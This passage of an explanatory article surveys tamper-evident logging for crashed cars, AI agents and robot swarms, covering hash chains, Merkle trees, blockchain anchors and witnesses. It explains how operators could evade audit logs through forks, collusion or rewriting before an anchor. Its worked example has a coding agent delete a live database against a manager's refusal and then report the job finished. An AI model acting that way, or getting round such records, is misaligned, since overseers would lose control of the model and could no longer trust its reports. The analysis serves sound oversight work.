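The acknowledgement mattered as much as the crash data because it gave the sender evidence that the receiver got the file, like the second half of a two-sided report in the stock market's audit trail. Without it, Tesla's statement that no snapshot could be found would have been much harder to challenge.

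Whether Tesla hid the data is still in dispute. Electrek accuses the company of withholding evidence. According to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*, Tesla said it had made a mistake and honestly hadn't thought the data were there. TechSpot's *Hacker's intervention exposes Tesla crash records, shifts legal precedent* reports that the judge, Beth Bloom, found no evidence of intentional withholding but ordered Tesla to pay what the plaintiffs had spent on retrieving the data. Because such an order only reimburses the other side, it gives a company little reason to search harder next time.

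In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.5 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, according to Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025). The plaintiffs mainly argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the roads it was built for and made sure that drivers paid attention. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) suggests that the jury agreed, and adds that the trial also included suggestions that Tesla had deleted data. Nobody outside the jury knows how much of the $200 million reflected the missing file. Tesla asked the court to reduce or overturn the award, arguing in part that the dispute over data had unduly influenced the outcome.

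### A crash report that left out the second half

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise had the taxi's record of the crash from the start.

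The taxi's cameras and sensors recorded this, and Cruise employees had seen the dragging by the next morning. US rules require companies to report crashes of automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Cruise's written reports described the collision but omitted the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had shown it only the video up to the first stop, and it had learned about the rest from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that employees had meant to let the video "speak for itself" and had not pointed out the dragging, and that a poor internet connection had interrupted some of the showings.

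California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024 the company agreed to a $1.5 million federal civil penalty over the reports, then admitted to filing a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service that December. The fines were small compared with what the business had cost, and losing the permits probably hurt the company far more.

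The omission shows why a regulator should not depend on a summary when the underlying record exists. Cruise's report could have misled even if every sentence in it were true. If companies had been required to submit the full recording with the report, anyone who watched to the end would have seen the dragging. As with Tesla, an accurate record is of little use if the company that holds it doesn't hand it over.

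### What automated cars must now record

Governments have started to prescribe recorders for automated cars. UN Regulation No. 157, which has applied since 2021 in countries that adopted it, covers cars that can drive themselves in a motorway lane. Each must carry a data storage system that records the date and time, to the second, of events such as these:

- the driver or the car switching the system on or off, and the means used
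- a request that the driver take over, and the reason for it
- the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre
- a manoeuvre that brings the car to a safe stop because the driver has not responded
- a serious failure or a detected collision.

The system must have room for 2,500 entries, which the regulation treats as six months of use, or about 14 entries a day. Once it is full, new entries may overwrite the oldest. The data must survive a serious crash and remain readable through a standard connection, so investigators should not have to hack the system to read it.

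These entries establish who was in control, which is what drivers and manufacturers are most likely to dispute. They reveal little about why the car acted as it did. The ethical black box would have logged sensor readings every few seconds, while the UN recorder stores no camera images and no record of how the software classified obstacles. A separate crash recorder logs speed and braking for a few seconds around an impact.

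China's mandatory standard GB 44497-2024, in force since 1 January 2026, requires recorders for automated driving to also store data about the car's motion, its surroundings, the operation of the driving system, and the actions and state of the people on board. An investigator could use this data to compare what the car detected with what it did, which the UN list of events doesn't allow.

Neither set of rules would have settled the American cases. The United States has not adopted the UN regulation, and Autopilot in 2019 was a driver-assistance system, so the human remained responsible and rules written for automated driving did not apply. Cruise already recorded more than the UN regulation requires, and the regulation leaves access to the data to national law. A more useful rule for crashes like these would prohibit a car from deleting its own copy of the data after a collision and require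 it to send the same file, or at least the file's hash, to someone other than the manufacturer.

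## How an agent's log is made tamper-evident, and what it costs

A car can protect one crash file by sending its hash to an outsider. But an AI agent may take thousands of actions a day, and an investigator may later ask about any of them. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) describe a recorder that needs to publish only one short value per hundred actions. They built it from standard cryptographic parts and measured what each part adds.

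The recorder works alongside the agent's harness, the software that drives an AI agent and carries out its tool calls (its requests to run a command, query a database or send a message). For each call it writes an entry with eight fields:

- the action the model proposed
- the policy checks that ran, and their verdicts
- any human approval
- the command that actually ran
- what changed as a result
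- the documents and earlier results the agent drew on, and whether it was working in a test or a live system
- the versions of the software
- the other agent, if any, that delegated the task.

The recorder leaves out the model's written reasoning, which varies between models, may contain private information and may be off limits under the provider's contract. An investigator could therefore learn that an agent deleted a database without approval, but not why the model proposed the deletion.

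The log holds a short record of each action, with the time, the tool's name and a hash of the full details. The details go into separate storage, where the operator can encrypt them. The recorder converts data to one fixed byte format before hashing it, because otherwise two programs could write the same data with the fields in a different order and get different hashes.

### Sealing four entries

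Suppose a coding agent deletes a company's live database, and its log of the job has four entries:

| Entry | What happened |
|---|---|
| e₁ | The agent read a request to clear the test database |
| e₂ | It asked a manager for permission to delete data, and she refused |
| e₃ | It deleted the live database |
| e₄ | It reported that the job was finished |

The operator would like entry 2 to read "approved".

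The recorder starts with a hash chain, in which each entry stores the hash of the one before. If the operator changes "refused" to "approved" in entry 2, the entry's hash no longer matches the value stored in entry 3. Deleting entry 2 or swapping it with entry 3 also breaks a link. But the operator can change or delete the last entry without breaking a link, because no later entry stores its hash. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) proposed linking hashes in this way so that nobody could back-date a document, even with the help of the time-stamping service.

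Next, the recorder combines the entries in a Merkle tree. It hashes each entry to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄, then hashes them in pairs until one value is left. With ∥ for joining two values end to end, the steps are:

h₁₂ = H(h₁ ∥ h₂)

h₃₄ = H(h₃ ∥ h₄)

M = H(h₁₂ ∥ h₃₄)

The final value M, called the root, depends on every entry, including the last. Once the recorder has stored M, a change to entry 4 is also detectable because it produces a different root.

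The tree also allows a short proof that one entry belongs to the log. To prove this for entry 3, the operator gives an auditor that entry, h₄ and h₁₂, but not the other three entries. The auditor hashes the entry to get h₃, hashes h₃ joined with h₄ to get h₃₄, then hashes h₁₂ joined with h₃₄. If the result equals M, entry 3 is in the log exactly as the auditor sees it. To pass off a false entry, the operator would need to find substitutes for h₄ and h₁₂ that still led to M, which a cryptographic hash function makes impractical.

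Proving that a hash tree contains a particular entry takes seven hashes if the tree has 100 entries and 20 if it has a million. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) found that a hash chain might need an 800-megabyte trace to prove that an event is in a log of 80 million, while their tree needed 3 kilobytes. They also showed how a log's keeper can prove that today's log extends yesterday's without sending either in full.

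The recorder closes a tree after a fixed number of entries, which Bindschaedler and colleagues call an epoch. It then links each epoch to the one before:

R_t = H(M_t ∥ R_{t−1})

Here M_t is the Merkle root of epoch t and R_t is its epoch root. The first epoch has no predecessor, so it uses 32 zero bytes in place of the previous epoch root. If the four entries form epoch 0, then R₁ depends on R₀, and R₂ depends on R₁. An operator who deletes all of epoch 1 can no longer show how R₂ was computed, so chaining the roots exposes the loss of a complete epoch.

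Finally, the recorder anchors each epoch root on a public blockchain by sending it to a contract, a small program that runs there. The contract stores the root, a reference to the previous root, the sender's address, the epoch number and the time. None of the log's contents go onto the blockchain.

Anchoring makes forked histories detectable. In a fork, the operator keeps two versions of the log that agree up to some point and then differ. The manager sees a version in which she refused, while the customer whose data the agent destroyed sees one in which she approved. Each version has its own valid chain and trees, so neither reader can find a fault in their copy. With an anchor, only one version matches the public root. If the operator anchors both under the same epoch number, the earlier anchor is treated as valid and the later one is evidence of misbehaviour.

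This works only if both readers look up the same contract and sender. The operator announces these separately, for instance in a signed notice. An operator could still maintain both versions by sending each reader a different notice, so the readers should compare notices too.

Anchoring is also the only one of the four steps that exposes an operator who edits an entry and recomputes every later hash. Doing so forks the log and removes the original branch.

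An auditor who wants to read an entry also needs its full details and the key to decrypt them. The recorder derives a separate key for each event from a key for its epoch, so an operator can release three events out of a thousand and keep the rest secret. An auditor who obtained the epoch key, for example under a court order, could read everything in that epoch. Destroying the epoch key would make the details unreadable, which may help with requests to delete personal data. If the operator loses the details and nobody else has a copy, the anchor still proves that a log existed, but no one can recover its contents.

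### What the tests measured

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a 10,000-entry log at ten positions and checked whether their verifier noticed:

| Protection | Edit | Deletion | Reordering | Fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hash chain | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Chain and Merkle trees | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Chain, trees and anchors | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

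The 90% means nine out of ten tested positions, deliberately chosen to include the last entry, the only one a chain leaves exposed. A single edit at a random position in a log of that length would go undetected about once in 10,000 times. The test log also ended where an epoch closed. In a running log with 100-entry epochs, up to 99 of the newest entries have no Merkle root yet, and someone could still alter the latest one undetected.

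The chain and trees detected 100% of edits and deletions, but in those tests the tamperer left the surrounding hashes unchanged. An operator who recomputed them would create a fork, which the chain and trees detected 0% of the time. The table is mainly evidence that the software applies the mathematics correctly, since an operator with something to hide would also recompute the hashes.

The overhead per event was small. With all protections on, the median event took 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes. A plain log took 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the recorder added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes, although the researchers describe the totals as additions. Most of the extra bytes come from the eight-field format, and sealing accounts for only 36.

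A machine that decides ten times a second has 100 milliseconds between decisions, about 2,000 times as long as the recorder usually takes to log an event. Roughly one event in a hundred takes around 30 milliseconds because the recorder has to close the epoch and sign a transaction. The researchers expect operators to run that step in the background.

These measurements come from one Apple computer and mostly from synthetic events. The real data were 38 events from five runs of SWE-agent, an AI coding agent, and included no approvals or delegations. On those events the full recorder added about 14 microseconds. The results give a good idea of the computing overhead, which depends little on what the agent is doing, but they don't show how the recorder would perform in a company with many agents and unreliable networks.

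The researchers also planted failures in simulated logs and searched for them. A text search of the plain log for the policy check on a destructive command returned 79 entries, only one of which was relevant. A search of the structured fields returned only that entry. The eight-field format alone produced this improvement, so operators could get it without chaining or sealing their logs.

Anchoring costs more, because a public blockchain charges for every transaction. The researchers sent 100 anchors to a test version of Base, a layer-2 chain, meaning a cheaper network that settles its transactions on a larger blockchain, in this case Ethereum. An anchor used 91,800 units of computing work on average. They assumed a fee of 0.01 billionths of an ether per unit and a price of $2,500 per ether, so one anchor costs

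91,800 × 0.00000000001 × $2,500 ≈ $0.0023.

Recording 100,000 events at 100 events per epoch takes 1,000 anchors and would cost $2.30. Placing those anchors directly on Ethereum would cost $6,885, assuming a fee 3,000 times as high. Nobody paid these amounts in the test, and fees on both networks fluctuate.

Longer epochs cost less but leave more time to rewrite events before they are anchored. If an agent logs one event a second, anchoring 100,000 events costs 23 cents with epochs of 1,000 events, which leave a gap of about 17 minutes, and $22.95 with epochs of ten events, which leave a gap of ten seconds. An operator can also delay an anchor until it has altered the log, so someone outside has to notice when an anchor is late.

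### Anchoring a million agents

These measurements give an estimate for a large fleet. A million agents that each log one event a second would produce 86.4 billion entries a day. At 512 bytes each, the entries would take up about 44 terabytes, compared with 23.5 terabytes for a plain log. With 100-event epochs, the fleet would need 10,000 anchors a second, or 864 million a day. At the assumed layer-2 fee, the anchors would cost just under $2 million a day, or about $2 per agent per day.

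Storage would probably be cheaper than that. The US stock market's audit trail cost $0.88 in cloud fees per million events in 2024. At that rate, 86.4 billion entries would cost about $76,000 a day, although log entries and market events differ in size. The $2 million is also probably an underestimate, since 10,000 extra transactions a second would increase demand for space on the chain and push up the fee.

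Most of this cost disappears if the agents share their anchors. Every 100 seconds, each agent sends its latest epoch root to a common service, which builds one more Merkle tree with the million roots at the bottom and anchors only the value at the top:

| Arrangement | Anchors a day | Layer-2 fees a day | Ethereum fees a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent anchors for itself | 864 million | $1.98 million | $5.9 billion |
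| One shared anchor every 100 seconds | 864 | $1.98 | $5,950 |
| One shared anchor an hour | 24 | $0.06 | $165 |

Using a shared tree makes proofs longer and entries wait longer to be anchored. An auditor needs 20 more hashes, or 640 bytes, to link an agent's root to the shared root. With a shared anchor every 100 seconds, an entry may wait up to 200 seconds, up to 100 for its own epoch to close and up to 100 more for the shared tree.

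The same saving is possible without a blockchain. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, compared the shared tree to a tournament with local, regional and global rounds. They suggested printing each day's final hash in a newspaper, where copies in many libraries would make it hard to alter. The company Surety has used these methods since 1995, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020), and Surety's *Our Technology* describes publishing a weekly hash in the *New York Times*. With blockchains, too, the cost depends on how often the service anchors and hardly at all on how many items it combines, according to *Stampery Blockchain Timestamping Architecture (BTA)* (2017). Peter Todd designed OpenTimestamps to fit an unlimited number of timestamps into one Bitcoin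 transaction.

The service that combines the roots receives only hashes, so it cannot read the agents' entries. It also cannot swap one root for another after anchoring. But it could omit or delay an agent's root, or withhold the 20 hashes that the agent needs for its proofs. An honest operator would notice at once and could anchor the root without the service for a fifth of a cent. Once the operator has the 20 hashes, it no longer depends on the service.

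Collusion between the service and an operator is more serious. The service could accept two different roots from one agent for the same period and put both in the tree. The operator would then have a valid proof for each version of a forked log. When each agent anchors its own root, the contract prevents this by treating the first root for each epoch number as the valid one. A shared anchor bypasses that rule and carries only the service's address. The service could restore the protection by giving each agent a fixed place in the tree and requiring the agent to sign its root. Outsiders would also need a list of the agents and their schedules to know when a root was missing.

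Someone has to check that the service follows these rules. For similar structures, Google recommends that ordinary users verify short proofs and a few dedicated auditors download the whole dataset. Here, one auditor with an ordinary internet connection could download all the roots, which come to about 28 gigabytes a day before signatures. The 44 terabytes of log entries would stay with the operators.

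*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) suggests that operators anchor approvals, data transfers and changes of privilege individually or immediately, and leave routine messages to periodic batches. It also warns against reading too much into an anchor's timestamp, which proves that an entry existed by then, not when the agent acted. Fees or delays can make two agents' anchors arrive out of order. To establish which agent acted first, an investigator needs links between the logs themselves. The flight recorder provides one when an agent takes on a task from another, because the receiving agent's entry includes the hash of the other agent's entry for the request.

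### Blockchain or outside witness

Whether any of this needs a blockchain is in dispute. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare five arrangements:

| Arrangement | Whom a checker must trust | What the parties must agree on first | Cost per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor | The operator | Not applicable | Zero |
| Signed digest | The holder of the signing key | The signer's key | Negligible |
| Transparency log | The log's keeper | Which log to use | Low |
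| Time-stamping authority | The authority | Which authority to use | Low |
| Public blockchain | That the chain keeps running | Nothing | Medium |

A signed digest is the log's latest hash, which the operator signs and gives to other parties. Amazon's cloud service offers something similar for its own logs. A time-stamping authority adds the date to a hash it receives and signs both. A transparency log is a public Merkle tree that a separate organisation keeps and only adds to. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, a 2013 internet standard. Browsers use digital certificates to tell genuine websites from impostors, and the public logs let a site's owner spot certificates it never requested.

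The argument for a blockchain applies when companies have not agreed in advance whose records count. Suppose one company's agent delegates a task to another company's agent, and the result does damage. Each company would object to the other's signing key or log server. Neither controls a large public blockchain, and anyone who has the log entry and its proof can check them against it, even if the operator has gone out of business. The researchers concede that companies with an agreed auditor may do better with a transparency log or a time-stamping authority, and they consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits.

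"Nothing" in the last row overstates the case. The parties still have to establish which contract and sender belong to the agent, and who will keep the entries and hand them over. The researchers discuss both conditions elsewhere in the paper. Many layer-2 chains also depend on a single company to put transactions in order. If that company ignores a user's transactions, the user can submit them directly to the main chain, but this takes longer. The tests included no other kind of anchor, so they provide no evidence that a blockchain works better than the alternatives.

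To detect tampering, an outside witness needs to store only two numbers from time to time, the count of records and the latest hash, according to Help Net Security. For a million agents, that is about 40 megabytes per round. The witness should keep the old values or require proof that each new log extends the last one, as Crosby and Wallach's method allows. If it only replaces the old hash with the new one, an operator can rewrite the log between visits and the witness will have nothing to compare it with.

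A witness or the keeper of a transparency log can also be dishonest. The keeper might show one version of the log to a regulator and another to a customer, which is a fork one level up. Certificate Transparency's designers recognised this danger and wanted users to compare the roots they had received, but left the method for later. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recorder for AI agents that uses a solution other researchers developed. Several independent witnesses must sign each new root before anyone accepts it, so the keeper would have to corrupt enough of them to show two versions. The recorder combines these signatures with a trusted timestamp and uses no blockchain. A timestamp alone would not prevent forks, because an operator could have both versions stamped on the same day and choose between them later.

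If the operator picks the witnesses, it may pick ones that will collude with it. Haber and Stornetta proposed using the document's hash to select them from a large pool. An operator could still keep changing a trivial detail until the hash selected colluding witnesses, so the scheme needs many witnesses. If a tenth of the pool is corrupt, getting three corrupt witnesses takes about a thousand attempts, which a computer can make in an instant, while getting 20 takes about 10²⁰ attempts.

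Some developers use no outside party. Microsoft's *ADR-0017* records a decision to protect the audit logs of its agent governance toolkit with a hash chain alone. The developers rejected a blockchain because it was complex to operate and too slow for decisions that must take less than a millisecond. The complexity is real, but speed matters less than they suggest, because an agent can keep working while its anchor is pending. They acknowledge that the chain offers no protection if someone replaces it entirely, as an operator with a motive to falsify the log would do.

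When a regulator has authority over all the operators, it can name the witness, and a blockchain adds little. A blockchain makes more sense for companies in different countries that have no common regulator and no agreement with each other. A shared anchor costs a few dollars a day, so the fee now matters little to the choice. A witness can also anchor its own root on a blockchain once a day, so that even the witness can't revise its history.

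### After someone takes over the machine

Anchoring a log does not ensure that its entries are true. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to protect logs on a machine that an attacker may eventually capture. An earlier version of the work, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, sets out the limits of any such design. Once attackers control the machine, they can make it write whatever they want, and cryptography can protect only the entries written before then.

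Their method protects those entries with a secret key that keeps changing. The machine and a trusted computer elsewhere start with the same key, A₀. The machine uses the current key to compute a code for each entry, then replaces the key with its own hash and destroys the old one:

A_{j+1} = H(A_j)

An attacker who arrives after the tenth entry finds only the key for the eleventh. Since nobody can run the hash function backwards, the attacker cannot compute the earlier keys or forge codes for the first ten entries. The attacker can still delete those entries, but the trusted computer holds A₀, can derive every later key from it, and will detect the gap at the next contact. Preventing deletion requires hardware that cannot erase. Schneier and Kelsey mention an investigator, Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer to keep its log on paper.

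The flight recorder has no such changing key, so an intruder can rewrite everything since the last anchor. With one event a second and 100-event epochs, that is up to 100 seconds of entries. Schneier and Kelsey treated this kind of gap as an engineering choice. The more often an operator expects break-ins, the more often the machine should report to the outside. If it could send each entry to a trusted computer immediately, earlier entries would need no further protection.

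These methods assume that the machine can be trusted until someone attacks it. But in a check on whether a company kept to the rules, the suspect may be the operator, who has controlled the machine from the first entry and could secretly keep a copy of A₀ and recompute every code. Crosby and Wallach therefore assumed that the log keeper was untrustworthy from the start and relied on regular checks by outsiders. Those checks catch changes to entries that someone has already committed to, but they can't show whether an entry was true when the machine wrote it. Seyedkazemi Ardebili says his own system has the same limit, since whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record that no later test will expose. None of these systems can reveal an action that never reached the recorder.

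Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest narrowing the problem with special hardware. A protected area of the processor would run the software that handles the agent's tool calls and issue a signed statement of which version was running. An outsider could compare that version with the published code instead of trusting the operator. They leave this to future work. An attacker who stole the hardware's signing key could still fake the statement.

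Machines can also store evidence of one another's logs. Schneier and Kelsey proposed that two machines periodically exchange their latest hashes and that each record the other's in its own log. Someone who captures one machine then can't rewrite its earlier entries without creating a mismatch with the hash stored on the other. With many machines, these exchanges link the logs into a web. This works well against an intruder who controls a few machines, but it offers much less protection if one operator owns them all and can rewrite every log at once.

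## Robots that keep their records on a shared blockchain

Robots can keep one shared log instead of exchanging hashes of separate logs. The roboticist Marco Dorigo's group at the Université Libre de Bruxelles has tested this in a swarm, using a blockchain with a copy on every robot. Every copy runs a smart contract, a program that compares the robots' reports and cuts off robots whose reports don't fit with the rest, so recording, judging and acting all happen inside the swarm.

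### From a sensor reading to a shared entry

Suppose one of 24 robots has driven across a black-and-white floor and estimates that 26% of it is white. The robot signs this estimate with its secret key and sends it to any robot within range, which passes it on. The robots take turns gathering the waiting reports into a block, which also contains the hash of the previous block. Each robot that receives the block checks it against the ledger's rules, adds it to its own copy and runs the contract on the new reports. Every robot runs the same program on the same inputs, so they all get the same result.

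Engineers call this method proof of authority. Only robots on a fixed list may create blocks, and a majority of them must agree on the state of the ledger. This method takes far less computing than Bitcoin's proof of work, in which machines compete to solve a puzzle by trial and error. Two robots that are out of contact may still create competing blocks, and the ledger then forks until the robots meet and settle on one branch.

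Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) point out in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* that investigators could read the whole swarm's messages from a single surviving robot and use the signatures to identify which robot sent each one.

### Paying for reports that agree

The group calls a robot Byzantine if its behaviour differs from what its designers intended, whether the cause is a loose screw or an attacker. It first tested the blockchain approach on simulated robots that had to choose between two options. *Managing Byzantine Robots via Blockchain Technology in a Swarm Robotics Collective Decision* (Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo, 2018) reports that the approach clearly outperformed an existing method when some of the robots were Byzantine.

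The 2023 experiments used up to 24 real robots on a floor 1.9 metres square, made up of 1,444 tiles, a quarter of them white. The robots wandered at random, sampled the floor once a second and could exchange messages only when within 10 centimetres of each other. They had to agree on the percentage of white tiles. The faulty robots always reported 0%, as a robot stuck on a black tile might.

Sending a report costs a robot 40 tokens. Once the contract has as many reports as there are robots, it takes their average as the swarm's estimate. In every later round, it discards reports that differ from the current estimate by more than 0.2, or 20 percentage points, and averages the rest. Robots whose reports are accepted get their 40 tokens back, plus a share of what the others forfeited. In a swarm of 16, if three robots have their reports rejected, they forfeit 120 tokens in total, and the other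 13 gain about nine each. Every robot also receives 20 free tokens at blocks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. These let all the robots start reporting, but they soon come too rarely to fund regular reports on their own. A robot that keeps sending bad reports runs out of tokens and can't send any more, although it can still drive around.

With no faulty robots, the median error was 0.6 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for a plain average that the researchers calculated afterwards without a blockchain. With nine faulty robots out of 24, the median error stayed below 2.2 points. The plain average got worse roughly in proportion to the number of faulty robots. For example, nine faulty reports of 0% and fifteen correct reports of 25% average 15.6%, more than nine points off. The researchers ran each setting five times with real robots and 20 times in simulation. In simulated swarms of up to 120 robots,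 a quarter of them faulty, the median error stayed below three points.

The comparison favours the blockchain because the plain average had no filter for outliers. A central computer that took the median of the 24 reports would also have stayed close to 25%, even if nine of them were zero. The experiment does show that cheap robots can filter reports and agree on the result without a central computer. *Blockchain technology for mobile multi-robot systems* (Dorigo, Pacheco and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier comparison in which the smart contract excluded Byzantine robots and existing decentralised methods failed.

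### Where the protection gives out

The protection held with up to nine faulty robots out of 24, the most the team tested. The team puts the limit at half, because anyone who controls more than half the robots can decide what the ledger contains.

A smaller group could do harm by sending false reports that stay within the accepted range. Once the estimate stands at 25%, the contract accepts any report between 5% and 45%. Nine robots that all reported 6% would pass the filter, earn tokens and pull the average down to about 18%. That seven-point error is more than three times the worst median error in the tests with 24 robots. Strobel and colleagues acknowledge that smarter Byzantine robots could get around their contract, which they deliberately kept simple. A narrower band would stop this attack but reject more honest reports. Even with the wide band, two honest robots in one run sent poor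 estimates before they had seen much of the floor and earned far fewer tokens from then on.

The first round is also a weak point, because the contract has no earlier estimate to filter reports against. With nine zeros, the first average would be about 16%, and under the published rule the contract would then accept further zeros. The swarm can recover because the mix of reports varies from round to round. If the honest reports are near 25%, any round with four or fewer zeros averages above 20%, and the contract rejects zeros from then on. This may partly explain why swarms with more faulty robots took longer to agree.

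### Two recorders for a single robot

A robot that works alone can still publish hashes of its log on a ledger that others keep. *Black Block Recorder* (White, Caiazza and colleagues, 2019) describes such a system for robots with limited computing power, battery life and bandwidth. Unlike the draft ethical black box, this system chains the log entries together and places some of the hashes beyond the operator's control.

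A robot's programs exchange messages under headings called topics, such as laser scans or wheel positions. The recorder keeps a separate hash chain for each topic and publishes 36-byte checkpoints, each containing an entry's number and hash. It can skip most checkpoints to save bandwidth. A later checkpoint still reveals a change, but an auditor may not be able to tell which message was altered. White and colleagues preferred a chain to Crosby and Wallach's tree because adding an entry takes the same small amount of work however long the log becomes. Checking the log is slower, but auditors do that on more powerful computers.

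The robot and the recorder must both sign each checkpoint, so forging a new entry requires both keys. The recorder keeps its key in a protected part of the processor. A smart contract accepts only checkpoints numbered in increasing order and lets the owner or the recorder permanently close a log. Someone who stole every key could add false entries but could not rewrite the published ones, as long as the ledger itself remained secure.

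The overhead appears modest for a TurtleBot3, a small research robot that produces about 1,000 messages, or 1.4 megabytes, a second. Publishing every checkpoint would take about 400 kilobits a second. Publishing one per topic per second would take about 110 kilobits a second, roughly 1% of the raw data volume. The ledger would grow by less than a kilobyte a second. To limit that growth, the ledger's keepers can drop all but the first and most recent checkpoints. The latest checkpoint still covers the whole log, provided the operator can produce every message.

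White and colleagues seem to have calculated these network figures from message sizes. They did measure processor load and lost messages, and both were close to the standard recorder's. But they ran that test on a 2.6 GHz Intel i7, so it provides little evidence of how a small robot's computer would perform.

Fernández-Becerra, González-Sanatamarta and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Trust in Autonomous Agents*, added a language model that answers questions about the log. They simulated a robot that had to visit three places in a hospital, sometimes with obstacles in its way, and a test version of the Ethereum blockchain. Over 108 runs they varied how many messages the recorder hashed, and compared the results with an unprotected log:

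| Messages hashed | Extra messages lost |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Under 5% |
| 1 in 50 | Under 10% |
| More on slow topics, fewer on fast ones | Under 10% |
| 1 in 10 | Could exceed 30% on topics with around 100 messages a second or more |

Processor use stayed around 30% in every setting, network traffic never exceeded 0.2 megabytes a second, and memory use varied by up to half a gigabyte. These are small amounts for the test server, which had six processor cores and 64 gigabytes of memory, but each robot in the Brussels swarm had only half a gigabyte of memory in total.

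Protecting more messages thus meant losing more of them. At the low-loss setting, this system hashes one message in 100 and leaves the rest out of its chain, so someone could alter the other 99 without changing any hash. The Black Block Recorder, by contrast, puts every message into its chain and publishes only some of the hashes. Messages about the status of the robot's journey arrive about every 36 seconds, so if the recorder counts each topic separately, the low-loss setting would protect about one of them an hour. The variable setting is better, because it hashes every message on the slowest topics.

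The language model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, retrieves relevant passages from a filtered version of the log, then writes an answer. It answered 16 questions six times for each of three scenarios. GPT-4 compared the 288 answers with reference answers and judged at least 75% correct in every scenario. In the scenario where an obstacle blocked the only door, the model sometimes failed to detect that the robot had abandoned a goal, which an investigator might need to know.

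Seventeen volunteers also gave mostly high marks to a sample of the explanations, but they disagreed widely about answers that didn't match the facts. Fernández-Becerra and colleagues chose a small model that ran on their own hardware, and a newer one would probably make fewer mistakes. Still, the blockchain protects only the hashes of the log and doesn't make the model's explanation of the log accurate. An investigator can use the explanation to find the relevant entries, but should then read the entries themselves.

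### What a ledger demands of moving robots

In early 2024, Dorigo and colleagues wrote that the field had only preliminary proofs of concept. They listed four unsolved problems: the limits of robots' hardware and connections, where to keep the ledger, how to authenticate information about the real world, and privacy.

Robots that move lose contact with one another. In the sparsest of the 2023 experiments, eight robots shared the full-size floor, and each was connected to an average of only 0.24 others. The swarm still reached agreement, though more slowly than larger swarms did. In a longer separation, a group cut off from every robot allowed to create blocks may have to stop adding to the ledger, and an attacker could exploit the split to gain a majority in one part of the swarm. Some newer ledgers let separated groups keep recording on their own branches and merge them later, but these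 ledgers don't put all entries in a single order, which makes smart contracts harder to run.

Agreement is also slow compared with a robot's reactions. The Brussels swarm waited at least 15 seconds between blocks, long enough for a robot that decides ten times a second to make 150 decisions. Shorter intervals cause more forks and traffic. Dorigo and colleagues therefore expect robots to use blockchains mostly for high-level or security-critical decisions and to control their movements locally. For example, a contract might exclude a robot after a collision, but the robot would still have to brake under its own control to avoid colliding.

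Storage was not a problem in the experiments. A simulated swarm of 120 robots produced 73.6 megabytes in ten hours, and the robots' 16-gigabyte cards could have held several weeks of this data. But every robot stores the whole swarm's reports, so the amount each one holds grows with the size of the swarm as well as with time. At the same rate per robot, a swarm of a million would add about 1.5 terabytes a day to each copy and fill a card in 16 minutes. Robots with occasional internet access could upload old blocks and keep only recent ones, or put hashes on the ledger and store large files elsewhere.

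Anyone with a copy of the blockchain can also read the reports, which is a concern when the robots belong to competing companies or work in people's homes. The contract's code is usually readable too, so an attacker could look up the 20-point band and stay just inside it. Publishing the code also lets honest outsiders find flaws, but attackers sometimes find them first. Dorigo and colleagues describe an attacker who used a flaw in an Ethereum contract to steal tokens worth more than $50 million.

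Ownership matters more for compliance, because a shared ledger, like exchanged hashes, gives a regulator little protection if one company owns all the robots. Having several owners would help, but someone would then have to decide which robots may join, and one owner might register many fake identities. Charging tokens for each message limits what those identities can do. The swarm could also copy important entries to an outside blockchain whenever it has a connection. Dorigo and colleagues favoured this hybrid but knew of no research on it for mobile robots.

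### When neighbours can check a sensor

A blockchain can ensure that every robot has the same reports and runs the contract correctly, but not that the reports are true. If a dirty lens makes a robot report that an occupied corridor is empty, the ledger stores the false report just as it would a correct one. Programmers call a source that feeds outside facts into a contract an oracle, and they call the difficulty of trusting that source the oracle problem.

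The floor experiment largely avoids this problem because the robots can check one another. They all measure the same unchanging floor, and most of them work properly. They also have to measure independently, but a robot could earn tokens by copying its neighbours' readings. To prevent this, Dorigo and colleagues suggest that each robot first submit only a hash of its reading, then reveal the reading once enough hashes have arrived. The robot would need to add random data before hashing, because anyone could otherwise discover the reading by hashing every percentage until one matched.

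The check fails when enough robots share a fault. If a bad software update made 20 of the 24 robots report 50% white, the average would be about 46%, and in the next round the contract would reject the four robots that still correctly reported 25%.

A correct report can also differ from the rest because only one robot was in the right place. If one farm robot reports a leaking chemical tank while the others report clean air, a contract like the one in Brussels would discard the warning. A better contract could send two more robots to check for the leak. That wouldn't help confirm that a pedestrian had briefly stepped in front of a delivery robot, because the pedestrian would be gone by the time the other robots arrived.

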